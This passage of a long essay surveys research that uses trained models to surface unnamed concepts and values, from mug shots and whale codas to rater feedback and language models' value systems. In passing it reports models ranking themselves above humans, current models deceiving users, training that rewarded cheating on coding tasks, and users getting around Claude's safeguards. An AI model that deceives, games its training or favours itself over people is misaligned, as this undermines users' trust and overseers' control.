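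The researchers also set aside 19,009 cases and did not use them until the journal had accepted the article. The main findings held on these cases, so they are unlikely to have come from trying many models on the same data. However, these cases came from the same county as the others, and judges elsewhere may react differently. It is also unclear whether the features cause the decisions. A judge hears the police account of the arrest, which the network never received, and a dishevelled look may be correlated with something in that account. In a laboratory experiment, volunteers playing the judge were more likely to detain defendants whose faces the researchers had randomly altered to look less well-groomed or less heavy. This supports a causal effect, though the volunteers were not judges.

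"Well-groomed" is a familiar concept, but even people working in a public defender's office and a legal aid society did not know that it predicted detention. Ludwig and Mullainathan acknowledge that their procedure cannot yield a concept that people do not yet understand, because people have to name whatever the network finds.

### A clue from generated whale sounds

Sperm whales exchange codas, short sequences of clicks that biologists have long classified by the number of clicks and their timing. Beguš, Leban and Gero (2023), in *Approaching an unknown communication system by latent space exploration and causal inference*, looked for other properties that might carry meaning. They trained a generative adversarial network on 2,209 recorded codas of the five most common types. In such a network, a generator produces sounds and a discriminator learns to tell them from real recordings. This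 generator also received a five-digit binary code, and a third network had to recover the code from the sound alone. The generator therefore had to produce convincing codas in which the digits made an audible difference. The researchers thought whales might encode information in the same properties that the generator varied.

To find these properties, they raised one digit far above its values in training and kept the rest of the input the same. For a measurable property *Y*, such as the number of clicks, the average effect of setting the digit to *t* instead of a baseline *t*′ is

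effect(*t*) = (1/*N*) · Σᵢ [*Y*ᵢ(*t*) − *Y*ᵢ(*t*′)],

where *i* runs over *N* = 2,500 random inputs. One digit mainly controlled the number of clicks. As it rose, the clicks also came closer together and at more regular intervals. Real codas with many clicks have the same tendency, although none of the training codas had more than five. This agreement with known facts gave some credibility to an unexpected result: the digits also controlled the average frequency of the sound and its acoustic regularity, which researchers had not previously considered as carriers of meaning.

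The result was still only a clue, because the researchers had to choose each property before testing it and so could not have found one they hadn't thought to measure. The training also rewards any property that is easy to vary and detect, whether or not whales pay attention to it.

People found the actual categories afterwards. In *Vowel- and Diphthong-Like Spectral Patterns in Sperm Whale Codas* (2025), Beguš, Sprouse and colleagues cut out the silence between clicks and examined the frequencies of what was left. They found that some codas have a single strong resonance below 10 kHz, at about 5,800 Hz, and others have two, at about 3,800 and 6,600 Hz. They called the two types "a" and "i" codas by analogy with human vowels, because the two lowest resonances are close together in [a] and far apart in [i]. In 78% of 1,375 codas, every click had the same pattern, which suggests that the whales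 control the pattern.

Some of the supporting evidence is weaker than it looks. Software agreed with the researchers' own labels on 80% to 100% of each whale's codas, but the researchers had chosen its settings for each whale to maximise that agreement. They excluded three whales with few recorded codas and no "i" codas, though one of these had 34 codas, so it may really lack the pattern. The resonances also shift with depth (correlation 0.59), as one would expect when pressure squeezes the air in a whale's head. Beguš and colleagues reply that both patterns occur at various depths. When two whales wore recorders at the same time, both devices also picked up almost the same sound.

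Outside biologists were not convinced. In Science News' *AI eavesdropped on whale chatter. It may have helped find something new*, Luke Rendell of the University of St Andrews called the comparison with vowels "completely nonsense". He suspects that the several pulses in each click create ripples in a recording that resemble the reported pattern. Stephanie King of the University of Bristol suggested that the pattern might reflect how aroused the animal is. Beguš replied that his team had also found the pattern in other laboratories' recordings, made with different equipment, but they had not published that work as of November 2025.

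In a follow-up paper, *The phonology of sperm whale coda vowels*, Beguš, Dąbkowski and colleagues (2026) report that "a" codas are generally longer and that "i" codas come in a short and a long version. These regularities would be odd if the difference between "a" and "i" codas were purely a recording artefact, but arousal could plausibly affect both length and frequency. Three of the five authors also worked on the 2025 paper, so this is not independent confirmation. So far nobody has shown that whales respond to the difference. If they do, it would be a better candidate for a wordless concept than anything in the mug shots, because people had to coin a term for it.

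### Searching a corpus for predictive features

The mug shots and the codas each needed a purpose-built method. Sparse autoencoders are easier to reuse, since the same list of candidate features can serve many different questions. Peng and colleagues recount how Rajiv Movva and colleagues used them in 2025 to ask what in a set of texts predicts some outcome, such as the number of people who click on a headline:

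1. *Encode.* A language model turns each text into a representation, and a sparse autoencoder rewrites it as a list of feature activations **z**.
2. *Select.* A regression picks the few features that best predict the outcome *y*. One common choice, LASSO, finds the weights **β** that minimise Σᵢ (*y*ᵢ − **β** · **z**ᵢ)² + λ‖**β**‖₁. The second term pushes most of the weights to zero.
3. *Label.* A language model compares texts that strongly activate a selected feature with texts that do not activate it, and describes the difference. The description becomes a hypothesis, such as "headlines about protests get more clicks".
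4. *Test.* A language model marks which texts contain the described concept, and the researchers check whether those texts really do get more clicks.

*Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) extends the second step so that researchers can control for variables they already know about. If political headlines attract more clicks, for instance, controlling for topic keeps the regression from selecting a dozen features that all represent politics.

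Movva and colleagues compared the procedure with asking a language model for hypotheses directly, with topic models and with counts of short phrases. The sparse autoencoder produced more statistically significant hypotheses, and human raters found them more helpful. The features it learned from headlines included protests and "how to" questions, and those from speeches in Congress included complaints that Congress was doing nothing. (The same team has also applied the method to people's preferences between chatbot answers.)

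All of these are ordinary concepts. The concepts that Peng and colleagues call "unknown" are existing ones that had not been applied. The third step almost guarantees this, because the labels consist of existing words.

### Why the same tool disappoints on known concepts

Peng and colleagues wrote their position paper after discouraging results for sparse autoencoders. Kantamneni and colleagues tested classifiers on 113 tasks that involved detecting a concept, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers trained on a sparse autoencoder's features did no better than those trained directly on the language model's representations, even when examples were scarce or badly labelled. Wu and colleagues tested 500 concepts and found that four simpler methods detected them better than sparse autoencoders did. Prompting and further training also steered the model better than amplifying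 a feature. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it would give sparse autoencoders lower priority.

According to Peng and colleagues, these tasks all start from a concept that someone has already chosen, and there are good alternatives to autoencoders for them. An autoencoder's features lose some of the information in the model's representation, so a classifier that uses the representation directly has an advantage. Language models have been trained to follow instructions, so the easiest way to make one talk about the Golden Gate Bridge is to ask it to. Neither classifiers nor prompting can produce a list of concepts that nobody has specified.

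Errors in a feature also matter less for discovery than for detection. A "protest" feature that misses half of the headlines about protests is a poor detector, but it may still suggest the right hypothesis, which the fourth step tests without using the feature.

This account fits the results, but Peng and colleagues drew the distinction after seeing them, and they support the positive side with only a handful of studies. They also cite work in which sparse autoencoders steer models well once researchers select the right features, so the division isn't strict. Researchers could test the position more fairly by choosing an outcome whose causes they already know, giving the data to people using different methods without telling them the causes, and counting how many each method recovers.

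Tolerating errors also depends on quick tests. A language model can mark another thousand headlines in a few minutes, but checking one hypothesis in biology may take years.

### Protein and genome models

Biological sequences are a promising place to look for unnamed concepts, because people cannot read them and a model may find patterns that nobody has looked for. In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou trained sparse autoencoders on the representations of ESM-2, a model trained to predict hidden amino acids in protein sequences. Many of the resulting features matched annotations in a protein database for known categories, such as the sites where a protein binds another molecule. Some of these features were also active in proteins whose database entries lacked the relevant annotation. Discoveries of this kind are useful and easy to check, but they add members to known categories rather than identify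 new ones.

Other features in *InterPLM* activated consistently but matched no annotation. Simon and Zou had a language model propose descriptions for them. These features are the closest these studies come to wordless concepts, and they are the hardest to confirm. A feature may match nothing because biologists have missed a category, because the database doesn't record a category they know well, or because the autoencoder split the activations arbitrarily. The third explanation needs to be ruled out first because many features change with the random seed.

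Evo 2, a model of DNA from all domains of life, is a similar case. Its developers trained a sparse autoencoder on its representations and found features that tracked the boundaries between the coding and non-coding parts of genes, and others that tracked viral DNA embedded in bacterial genomes. Biologists already had names for both, so neither is a new category. But the training data didn't label them, so the features show that the model learned real biology, which is some reason to take its unfamiliar features seriously.

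Peng and colleagues also mention work by Adams and colleagues, who found features in protein models that predict properties such as how well a protein withstands heat. They describe these results as hypotheses about how structure encodes function. Confirming one would require changing the amino acids in question and measuring whether the protein's stability changes.

### DNA fragments and Alzheimer's disease

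Prima Mente and the interpretability company Goodfire have claimed a medical discovery. Prima Mente built Pleiades, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 1.9 trillion tokens of human DNA and methylation, the small chemical tags that help regulate genes. It then trained a classifier on top of Pleiades to detect Alzheimer's disease from DNA fragments circulating in the blood, using data from 81 people, about half of them with a diagnosis. Goodfire examined how the classifier worked.

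Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* reports that probes could read both methylation and fragment length from Pleiades' representations. To find out which of them the diagnosis depended on, which the probes did not show, Goodfire trained a sparse autoencoder and traced the classifier's output back to the autoencoder's features. Nine features accounted for most of the performance, and all nine correlated strongly with fragment length. This was surprising because earlier work had linked Alzheimer's to methylation and not to length.

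The companies then tested the idea without Pleiades. They computed seven measures of fragment length in each of 354 regions of the genome, which gave 2,478 candidates, and kept the 11 that a selection procedure chose in at least 90 of 100 resamplings of the training data. They tested a simple regression using those 11 on 25 people from another cohort. The scores below are AUROCs, the chance that a classifier ranks a random patient above a random healthy person, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

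| Measures used | AUROC in the second cohort | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56 to 0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29 to 0.79 |
| Proportions of cell types | 0.54 | 0.31 to 0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66 to 0.97 |

Fragment length did better than guessing, but with 25 people its true score could be anywhere from barely useful to excellent. The intervals for length and methylation overlap widely, so the data do not establish that length is the better marker. The final classifier scored 0.51 on a set of Parkinson's patients, which is consistent with it detecting something specific to Alzheimer's.

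The companies reported these results themselves, and they say that validation in larger cohorts is under way. They also say that fragment length might track the disease or might merely correlate with something else about the samples. In a separate description of the project, Goodfire lists difficulties that include a small dataset, confounders and uncertainty about which signals would generalise. The "novel class" of the title is also an existing concept, since cancer researchers already use fragment length for early detection. The new part is the proposed link to Alzheimer's.

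### How such discoveries fail

A model can predict well by using a shortcut, a regularity that holds in its data for uninteresting reasons. In 2024, Hill, Koback and Schilling trained networks on knee X-rays to predict whether patients avoided refried beans or beer, and the networks did better than chance. Avoiding these foods almost certainly doesn't change the knees in a way X-rays can show. The networks probably detected signs of who the patients were and where the X-rays were taken, which were related to diet. Someone who knew only the accuracy might have concluded that drinking beer has a visible effect on the knees.

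In the Alzheimer's study, the model could have learned a shortcut if one group's blood had been stored longer and its DNA had broken down further. A second cohort would expose this only if its samples were handled differently. New data is therefore most useful when it comes from researchers who use different procedures and equipment. The mug shots that Ludwig and Mullainathan set aside were not collected that way, but the unpublished whale recordings from other laboratories may have been.

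Other patterns disappear when researchers test them on new people. If none of the 2,478 length measures had any link to Alzheimer's and a researcher tested each at the usual 5% level, about 124 would still pass by chance. Resampling the same 81 people gives limited protection against this, because a coincidence in the original group tends to recur in the resamples. For example, the companies used the same procedure on the same people to select the methylation measures, whose scores in the table were barely better than guessing in the second cohort. The sample is too small for this result to refute the earlier research on methylation, but it shows that a pattern found in 81 people may not hold in another group.

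One safeguard is to fix the candidate hypotheses before looking at the data. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) argues for pairing the generation of many hypotheses with equally large-scale testing. It notes that training a sparse autoencoder on an outside collection of texts in effect generates the hypotheses in advance. Researchers then know how many they are testing and can correct for that number.

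Even a reliable feature can get the wrong label. Suppose a feature is active in 1,000 headlines, and the 20 that activate it most are all about street protests. A language model that sees only those 20 will label it "protests", although the other headlines may show that it responds to any crowd, including concerts and football matches. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes the usual check, which samples documents from across the feature's whole range, has a language model write the label, and then has it predict the feature's activations in other text from the label alone. The correlation between predicted and real activations measures how well the label fits. However, a feature that existing words cannot capture gets a low score, just like a feature with a careless label, so the score alone cannot identify concepts that have no name.

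Finally, a discovery can be sound without being new. A statistical check for known variables, like the one on the mug shots, covers only the variables the researchers thought of and could measure. Asking practitioners and searching the literature in neighbouring fields also help. In the whale research, earlier studies had reported that some echolocation clicks have several frequency peaks that shift with depth. Beguš and colleagues say their new finding is that frequency peaks form consistent patterns across a whole coda.

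### Why these cases give no success rate

We know about these cases because they succeeded, so they don't show how often a trained model leads to a new category. If five teams publish such a discovery, readers can't tell from the papers whether six teams tried or five hundred did, with the rest finding nothing worth writing up.

Researchers also seldom report how many models, layers or features they examined in a study before they found one with an interesting interpretation. Ludwig and Mullainathan do say that they ran many models while writing their article, which is why they locked data away.

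Some studies report how many of their candidates passed each test. Schut and colleagues gave the share of AlphaZero's candidate concepts that each filter removed, and Movva and colleagues counted how many of their hypotheses reached statistical significance. But these rates apply to candidates within data sets the researchers chose, and the criteria differ. A statistically significant hypothesis about headlines may be something editors already know, while a whale sound may be new but mean nothing to whales.

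To estimate a real success rate, researchers would have to choose a set of problems in advance, apply the same method to all of them and publish every outcome. Specialists who did not know which proposals came from a model would then judge whether each was new, and other teams would test the ones judged new on their own data.

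## Searches for values nobody specified

A network can learn to predict people's moral judgements without any theory of what those people care about. Researchers can then look for regularities the network has learned that their own theories leave out, much as Ludwig and Mullainathan did with judges' decisions. Other researchers have searched language models' answers for values that nobody listed in advance.

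### Principles missing from a moral theory

The Moral Machine is an online experiment that asks people whom a driverless car should kill when it can't spare everyone. It collected roughly forty million decisions from more than two hundred countries. *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019) uses about 15 million of these decisions, in which an empty car must hit one of two groups of pedestrians. The groups are drawn from twenty types of character, such as a girl, a female doctor and a dog. The dilemmas also vary in which group is in the car's path and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally.

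Their hand-built theory gives each side a value and predicts that people will tend to save the side with the higher one:

value of a side = Σᵢ *u*ᵢ*l*ᵢ + Σₘ λₘ*f*ₘ.

Here *u*ᵢ is the value people place on a character of type *i*, and *l*ᵢ is the number of such characters on that side. In the second sum, which covers moral principles, *f*ₘ is 1 if principle *m* applies to the side and 0 if it doesn't, and λₘ is the principle's strength. If one side's value is higher by 1, the theory predicts that 73% of people will save it. The theory started with two principles. A side lost value if saving it required the car to swerve, and also if its pedestrians were crossing illegally.

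The researchers then improved the theory in a loop:

1. Train a neural network to predict the same decisions, with no theory built in.
2. Fit the theory to the decisions.
3. List the dilemmas on which the theory and the network disagree most.
4. Work out what these dilemmas have in common, add it to the theory as a new principle, and return to step 2.

Comparing the theory with a network's predictions can be more useful than comparing it with the decisions themselves, because the decisions are noisy. If they equal a true pattern *f* plus noise with variance σ², the theory's average squared error against the data is σ² plus its average squared error against *f*. Among millions of dilemmas, the largest gaps between theory and data therefore tend to come from noise. With enough decisions to learn from, the network's predictions come closer to *f* than the raw data do. The table gives the share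 of people who chose to kill the human side in two kinds of dilemma.

| Dilemma | People's decisions | Theory | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four people in the car's path, or a dog and three cats | 99.4% | 11.5% | 16.8% |
| A person crossing illegally in the car's path, or an animal crossing legally | 30.1% | 69.9% | 27.2% |

The first dilemma had the largest gap between theory and data. In 44 similar dilemmas, only 11.3% to 25.5% of people chose to kill the humans, so the 99.4% recorded for this one is almost certainly an error. The theory was wrong about the second dilemma because its penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally added up to more than the difference in worth between a person and an animal. Agrawal and colleagues therefore added a principle that humans take priority over animals, regardless of the crossing signal or the car's direction.

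This principle will surprise few people, and the designers of the Moral Machine deliberately set humans against animals in many dilemmas. But the concept "human versus animal" was unlabelled in the network's input, which gave only the number of each type of character on each side, the car's position and the crossing signal. When the researchers supplied the designers' six contrasts directly, the network did better with small amounts of data but no better with large amounts, which suggests that it had formed the contrasts itself by then.

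Later rounds produced less obvious results. The improved theory made wrong predictions when the human was a criminal, so the researchers added an exception. They published their predictions, then tested the exception on new participants. When people chose between a human and a dog, they saved criminals between 11% and 28% less often than they saved other men. Two other patterns held up mostly or entirely. People excused children for crossing illegally if no adult was with them. When there was no crossing signal, people gave women and athletes in the car's path the benefit of the doubt but treated men and large people almost as if they were crossing illegally.

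The final theory predicted 76.8% of decisions, up from 75.6% at the start and the same as the network. The changes refined a theory that already worked fairly well. The new participants faced the same kind of dilemma as the old ones, so the experiments confirm the patterns in such dilemmas but don't show how people treat criminals or children in other situations.

### What raters reward in chatbot answers

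Chatbot developers collect moral and practical judgements on a large scale to train their models. A rater sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) took the sparse autoencoder method they had used on headlines and applied it to seven collections of these comparisons.

They convert both answers into lists of numbers, subtract one list from the other, and train a sparse autoencoder on the differences. It has 32 features, of which about four are active for any pair. A language model then describes each feature, and a regression estimates how much each one matters to raters:

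P(rater prefers answer A) = σ(α + β*z* + γℓ), where σ(*t*) = 1 / (1 + *e*⁻ᵗ).

The feature's value *z* is positive if answer A has more of the trait and negative if B has more. The researchers control for the difference in length, ℓ, because raters often favour longer answers.

The first two steps don't use the raters' choices, but they show which values a search could find. A value can turn up in feedback data only if the models that wrote the answers varied it. If both answers to every question are equally religious, for example, nobody can learn from the collection whether raters like religious answers. In one collection, PRISM, the answers came from 21 different models and differed mainly in style and in whether they engaged with the question. In another, Community Alignment, a single model had instructions to write answers with diverse values, and the differences were more often about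 content.

The table shows some of the preferences the researchers found. Each number is the average change in an answer's predicted chance of winning when the answer has that feature.

| Collection | Feature of the answer | Change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the user's request | −31 |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |
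| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with violent or illegal requests | −14 |
| Reddit | Uses slang or informal language | +7 |

LMArena is a website where visitors compare chatbots. When the refusal feature was strong, one answer typically refused a harmful request while the other often complied, and visitors overwhelmingly voted for the one that complied. A developer who trains on these votes to make a chatbot more helpful also trains it to be less safe.

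The raters probably marked down sustainability because it was irrelevant, not because they didn't care about the environment. Movva and colleagues read the examples and found that sustainability usually had nothing to do with the question, and 75% of the raters identified as being in the political centre or on the left. A model that learned to imitate the raters might still mark down sustainability where it did matter, and would then have picked up a preference that neither the raters nor the collectors held.

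The features capture a good part of what drives the raters' choices. They improved on guessing by about two thirds as much as a full reward model, which is a network trained to imitate raters. Some raters had also explained their choices in writing. A language model judged that 60.4% of these explanations matched at least one active feature, compared with 33.3% for randomly chosen inactive features.

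These preferences are all correlations, and visitors to LMArena may have objected to something else about the refusals, such as a preachy tone. But the researchers showed that these votes affect what a model learns. They reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs with the strongest refusal feature and trained a new reward model. It scored 46.2% on a safety test, up from 8.9% for the original model (guessing would give 25%), and did about as well as the original on everything else.

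Other methods also turn feedback into readable descriptions. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis et al., 2025) compresses it into a short list of written principles. Movva and colleagues report that their method found more than 1.5 times as many statistically significant preferences as Inverse Constitutional AI, which missed the unsafe votes on LMArena. *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026) describes a model made up of twenty specialised parts, called experts, that learn to predict different kinds of comparison. One expert mostly handles requests for advice about a personal, professional or academic problem. That category is readable, but it describes what people were asking about, so it would be a stretch to call it a value.

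### The values Claude expresses in conversation

In *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic researchers looked for values in the answers of the company's own model, Claude. They started with 700,000 conversations that users had with Claude over one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 in which Claude had to make subjective judgements, since purely factual requests reveal little about values.

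The researchers counted as a value any consideration about what is good or desirable that appeared to guide an answer. To protect users' privacy, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, rather than a person, read the conversations in bulk and listed the values that the assistant had stated or shown. For example, if a user complained that a job didn't suit them, Claude might label the assistant's suggestion to reshape the role "personal agency" and a suggestion to use the job to learn new skills "professional growth". An algorithm then grouped similar labels, and the researchers edited the names of the groups.

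The result was 3,307 different values in five broad families, which were practical, epistemic (concerned with knowledge and truth), social, protective and personal. Practical and epistemic values made up more than half of all mentions. The most common individual values were helpfulness, in 23.4% of the conversations, and professionalism, in 22.9%. Three quarters of the values each occurred less than 0.04% of the time.

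Many of the values Claude expressed depended on the subject. "Healthy boundaries" was unusually common in advice about relationships, and "historical accuracy" in discussions of controversial events. The values also depended on the user. Claude expressed the same value as the user about 20% of the time when it supported the user's values, compared with 1.2% when it strongly resisted them. The researchers traced some very rare labels, such as "dominance" and "amorality", to conversations in which users had possibly got around Claude's safeguards. In these cases the search did find something nobody had specified, but it was more useful for detecting possible faults than for learning about ethics.

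The main limitation is that a Claude model labelled answers from Claude models. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that its training to be helpful may predispose it to see helpfulness, which came top of the list. They argue that it may also understand the reasons behind such answers better than an outside labeller. Human reviewers judged the labels accurate 98.8% of the time in the sample they checked, so Claude was not simply making them up. But accepting a label is easier than choosing it independently. A reviewer could agree that an answer shows "personal agency" and still have chosen "initiative" if asked first.

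For the same reason, the total of 3,307 values depends as much on English as on Claude. "Patient autonomy" and "learner autonomy" count as two values, and a labeller with a smaller vocabulary would have found fewer. The privacy filter also removed anything that occurred in only one or a few conversations, so probably no one would have seen a very unusual value.

### Fitting a utility function to forced choices

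*Values in the Wild* lists values without showing how Claude would trade one off against another. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tried to measure such trade-offs in language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They then showed pairs of these to 23 models and asked which state each model would prefer, requiring it to answer "A" or "B".

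Because models may favour whichever option comes first, the researchers asked each question in both orders and combined the answers. They then fitted a *utility function*, which gives every outcome a number so that higher numbers go with preferred outcomes. In the version they used, each outcome *x* has an average utility μ(*x*) and a variance σ²(*x*), and the model chooses *x* over *y* with probability

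P(*x* ≻ *y*) = Φ( (μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If *x* has an average utility 1 higher than *y* and both variances are 0.5, the formula gives Φ(1), or about 84%. A fitting procedure looks for the averages and variances that best reproduce the observed choices. If no numbers fit well, the choices don't come from any single ranking.

The numbers fitted well for the larger models. The researchers also looked for cycles, in which a model prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*. A model that chose at random would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples, but the largest models did so in less than 1%. Larger models were also more decisive, and more consistent when the researchers presented the same comparison in different ways.

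Mazeika and colleagues conclude that "value systems" have emerged in language models "in a meaningful sense". They also report preferences they call shocking, including cases where a model valued itself above humans.

Khan and colleagues reported in 2025 that answers of this kind shift with the wording and format of the question. This result and the finding of coherence can both be true. Suppose a model ranks three outcomes *x*, *y*, *z* in one format and *z*, *y*, *x* in another. Neither ranking contains a cycle, and a different utility function fits each perfectly. Checking for cycles within one format can't reveal that the ranking depends on the format. Researchers would have to fit a separate function for each format and compare the results.

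Combining the two orders solves only part of the problem. A model that always answers "A" ends up with 50% for every pair, which the method treats as indifference. This convention is reasonable, but the data can't distinguish such a model from one that really has no preference. The forced choice also prevents a model from saying that it doesn't rank two outcomes, or that the question makes no sense. Mazeika and colleagues report that larger models are more consistent across variations, which suggests that part of the instability is a weakness of smaller models. How much instability remains in the largest models depends on how widely the questions vary.

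A model can also make coherent choices without valuing what it ranks highly. If it ranked outcomes only by how cheerful their descriptions sounded, its choices would contain almost no preference cycles and a utility function would fit them well, but that wouldn't mean the model was trying to make the world more cheerful. Mazeika and colleagues mainly used stated preferences, and a good fit to those doesn't show that the same ranking guides a model when it books flights or writes code.

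Huang and colleagues raise a related doubt about questionnaires designed for people. Language models answer them in systematically different ways than people do, so a model's high score for "valuing hedonism" may mean little. The researchers' own method avoids artificial questions, but it can't hold the situation constant while changing one option, which is the main advantage of the forced choice.

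### New values or new descriptions of familiar ones

None of these four studies found a value that people had no word for. Agrawal and colleagues came closest to a finding about ethics with the exception for criminals, but they point out that sociologists and psychologists had long described how people treat criminals as less than fully human. This idea was unapplied, in the terms used for concepts, until the study showed that it held in driverless-car dilemmas and that a theory needed a separate rule for it.

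The values that Claude expressed were also familiar. Huang and colleagues compared them with two established lists of human values, by the psychologists Shalom Schwartz and Milton Rokeach, and found a counterpart for everything on both. Claude's list has much more on subjects such as logical coherence, which the psychologists mostly left out. This difference is unsurprising, since people use Claude for mental work.

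The methods would have had trouble finding anything stranger. Movva and colleagues kept only features whose English descriptions predicted where they would be active, so they would probably have discarded any value that is hard to describe in English. Their features also miss about a third of what a reward model can predict. Some of that third may reflect values, but it could just as easily reflect factual accuracy or details of style that 32 features can't capture.

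Discovering a value that people had never named would only show what they prefer, not whether that preference is good. A new principle improves the Moral Machine theory if it helps predict people's decisions, even if the principle is a prejudice. For example, the theory became more accurate when it included a rule that denied men and large people the benefit of the doubt, but few people would want a car to follow that rule.

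In the work on feedback, Movva and colleagues reversed a thousand votes because they considered the voters wrong. They left the preference for headings and lists alone, although a third of a million votes for bullet points wouldn't show that bullet points are good either. Deciding which preferences to correct and which to respect takes additional judgement, because the regression represents both as a coefficient β.

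Description can still contribute to ethics, because people often revise a judgement once they see what it depends on. Someone who learns that they excuse athletes but not large people may decide to treat both alike, while someone who learns that they excuse children may be happy to continue. To test this, researchers would have to show participants the principle behind their choices and ask whether they stand by it, whereas Agrawal and colleagues asked only for more choices.

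### Whether language models have learned what "good" means

Some researchers make the stronger claim that a model trained on human judgements can learn something better than a summary of them. David Dalrymple (davidad) defended this view in *Dialogue*, a 2026 written debate with an opponent named Gabriel about whether there is a natural abstraction of good.

According to davidad, language models went from mirroring human values to grasping "the natural abstraction of what it means to be Good" somewhere between GPT-4 (2023) and Claude Opus 4.5. His explanation is that the most efficient route to general ability involves learning practically all human concepts, including moral ones, and then correcting them by finding more coherent versions. He accepts that a system can be strategically brilliant and have no morals, and he once took AlphaZero as strong evidence that ability and morality are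 separable. He now thinks that in practice systems usually develop both together, which would make it much easier to build systems that behave well.

Gabriel replied that neither people nor machines have discovered any such abstraction. He argued that human morality works tolerably in situations close to everyday experience and fails badly outside them. Someone who had grasped what is good should be able to say which constitutions are better, what an all-powerful ruler should do, and how to handle abortion or the selection of embryos. Davidad answered some of these questions. He said the moral weight of abortion is very small in the first weeks and extremely severe once the fetus could survive outside the womb. Gabriel disputed whether that ability marks a moral difference, since babies can't survive without their parents either, and neither could show that the other was wrong.

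They also disagreed about what a natural concept of good should look like from the outside. Gabriel thought it should resemble the integral in calculus, which has an agreed definition, whole classes of solved problems and standard tools for new ones. Davidad answered that people worked out the area of a circle centuries before anyone defined the integral. In his view, the right to life, the rule of law and the protection of animals are early solutions to special cases. Gabriel thought these had too many exceptions to count as solutions. He suspects that "morals" covers several concepts with no common core.

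In terms of natural latents, that suspicion amounts to denying redundancy. A single concept of good would be natural if one could recover it from separate parts of moral life, such as how people judge promises and how they judge cruelty to animals. If each part has its own standard, different learners may have nothing to converge on. Agreement among today's models would not settle the question, since the convergent abstraction hypothesis also predicts agreement.

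Davidad's evidence is mostly his own experience of talking to models. He says that question-and-answer tests don't capture the abstraction at all, but that a person with more than a thousand hours of practice can get a good sense of a new model in about two hours. He admits that a conviction formed this way should make others suspicious. Gabriel objects that models give contradictory answers depending on the prompt, that the answers a person draws out tend to reflect that person's own psychology, and that people who spend long hours with a model come to share its habits of thought. He would have more trust in someone who had placed models in many realistic situations and recorded whether the models acted well.

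A commenter proposed a test that needs less judgement, which is to compare a model's answers across languages. Moral schools and political cultures disagree, and a model trained on text from all of them might have learned only what each one calls good. According to the commenter, early versions of the Chinese model DeepSeek sometimes answered contested questions differently depending on the language used, and moralised more about drug use in Russian. Such differences would count against a single concept of good, unless they reflected only tact or local knowledge. Agreement across languages would be weaker evidence for a single concept, because developers can also train a model to give uniform answers.

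Gabriel's most important distinction is between what is good and people's understanding of it. He thinks a model can learn people's understanding more easily, since everything in its training data is evidence of what people have thought and said. A model that makes people's views more coherent may get closer to the truth about ethics, if there is one, or may only produce a tidier version of common opinion. Davidad predicts that classic moral dilemmas will largely dissolve by 2032. His case would be stronger if people came to accept a model's solutions after examining the reasons, although Gabriel would want to know whether the reasons or long exposure to models had persuaded them.

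The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky popularised an older argument that value is fragile. Human values have many parts, and if a powerful system shaped the future by all of them except one, that future could be nearly worthless. A system that lacked only the dislike of boredom, for example, might repeat a single excellent experience forever. So a concept of good that agrees with people in almost every ordinary case may still be unsafe to maximise. The image classifiers show a mild form of this problem when their most apple-like picture isn't an apple.

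Davidad accepts that models' grasp of good is imperfect. He compares them to a student who understands differentiation but still makes mistakes in an exam, and who will improve with practice because the underlying idea is right. But students improve at calculus partly because they can check their answers. It is much less clear how a model could check its moral judgments, particularly in situations that no person has faced.

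John Wentworth distinguishes values from the things values are about, which helps separate the plausible part of the thesis from the doubtful part. People care about friends, pain, promises and forests. These patterns leave traces in many places in the world, so there is some reason to expect different learners to form concepts of them. How much people care about each one is a fact about people. A learner that had never encountered humans might well have a concept of a forest, but it would have no particular reason to give forests the same importance that humans do. Language models do encounter humans, in great detail, and can also learn how much people care about each thing. But they would be learning facts about one species, and the argument from natural abstractions gives no assurance that they would get those facts exactly right. The fragility argument applies to errors of this kind.

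Another commenter on the debate pointed out that a model may have a concept of good without having good as a goal. The two debaters agree more here than elsewhere, and both say that current models often deceive their users. Gabriel takes this as a reason to distrust the whole thesis. Davidad blames reinforcement learning on programming tasks, which he thinks rewarded cheating, and instructions that prime models to be adversarial. If he is right, a model can have an excellent concept of good and still act against it wherever its training rewarded something else.

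## Why patterns and behaviour underdetermine an objective, in theory

Two chess players can share every concept of the game and still want opposite results. Suppose that one grandmaster is playing for a title and that another, equally strong, has taken a bribe to lose. Both need to know which moves endanger a king and which trades lose material. Each in effect picks the move *a* with the highest value of

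Σₒ P(*o* | *a*) · *u*(*o*),

where P(*o* | *a*) is the probability that move *a* leads to outcome *o*, and *u*(*o*) measures how much the player wants that outcome. If three moves offer winning chances of 70%, 50% and 20%, the honest player picks the 70% move and the bribed player the 20% move. King safety, mobility and similar concepts help a player to estimate P, which is the same for both. Only *u* differs, and even perfect knowledge of P would not reveal it. When AlphaZero played against itself, a single network evaluated positions for White and for Black, so one set of concepts served two opposed aims.

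Someone who knew all of a network's weights could in principle calculate everything it would do, so whatever functions as *u* must be in those weights. But a list of the categories the network has learned doesn't show how they affect its choices.

### When the world model includes people's goals

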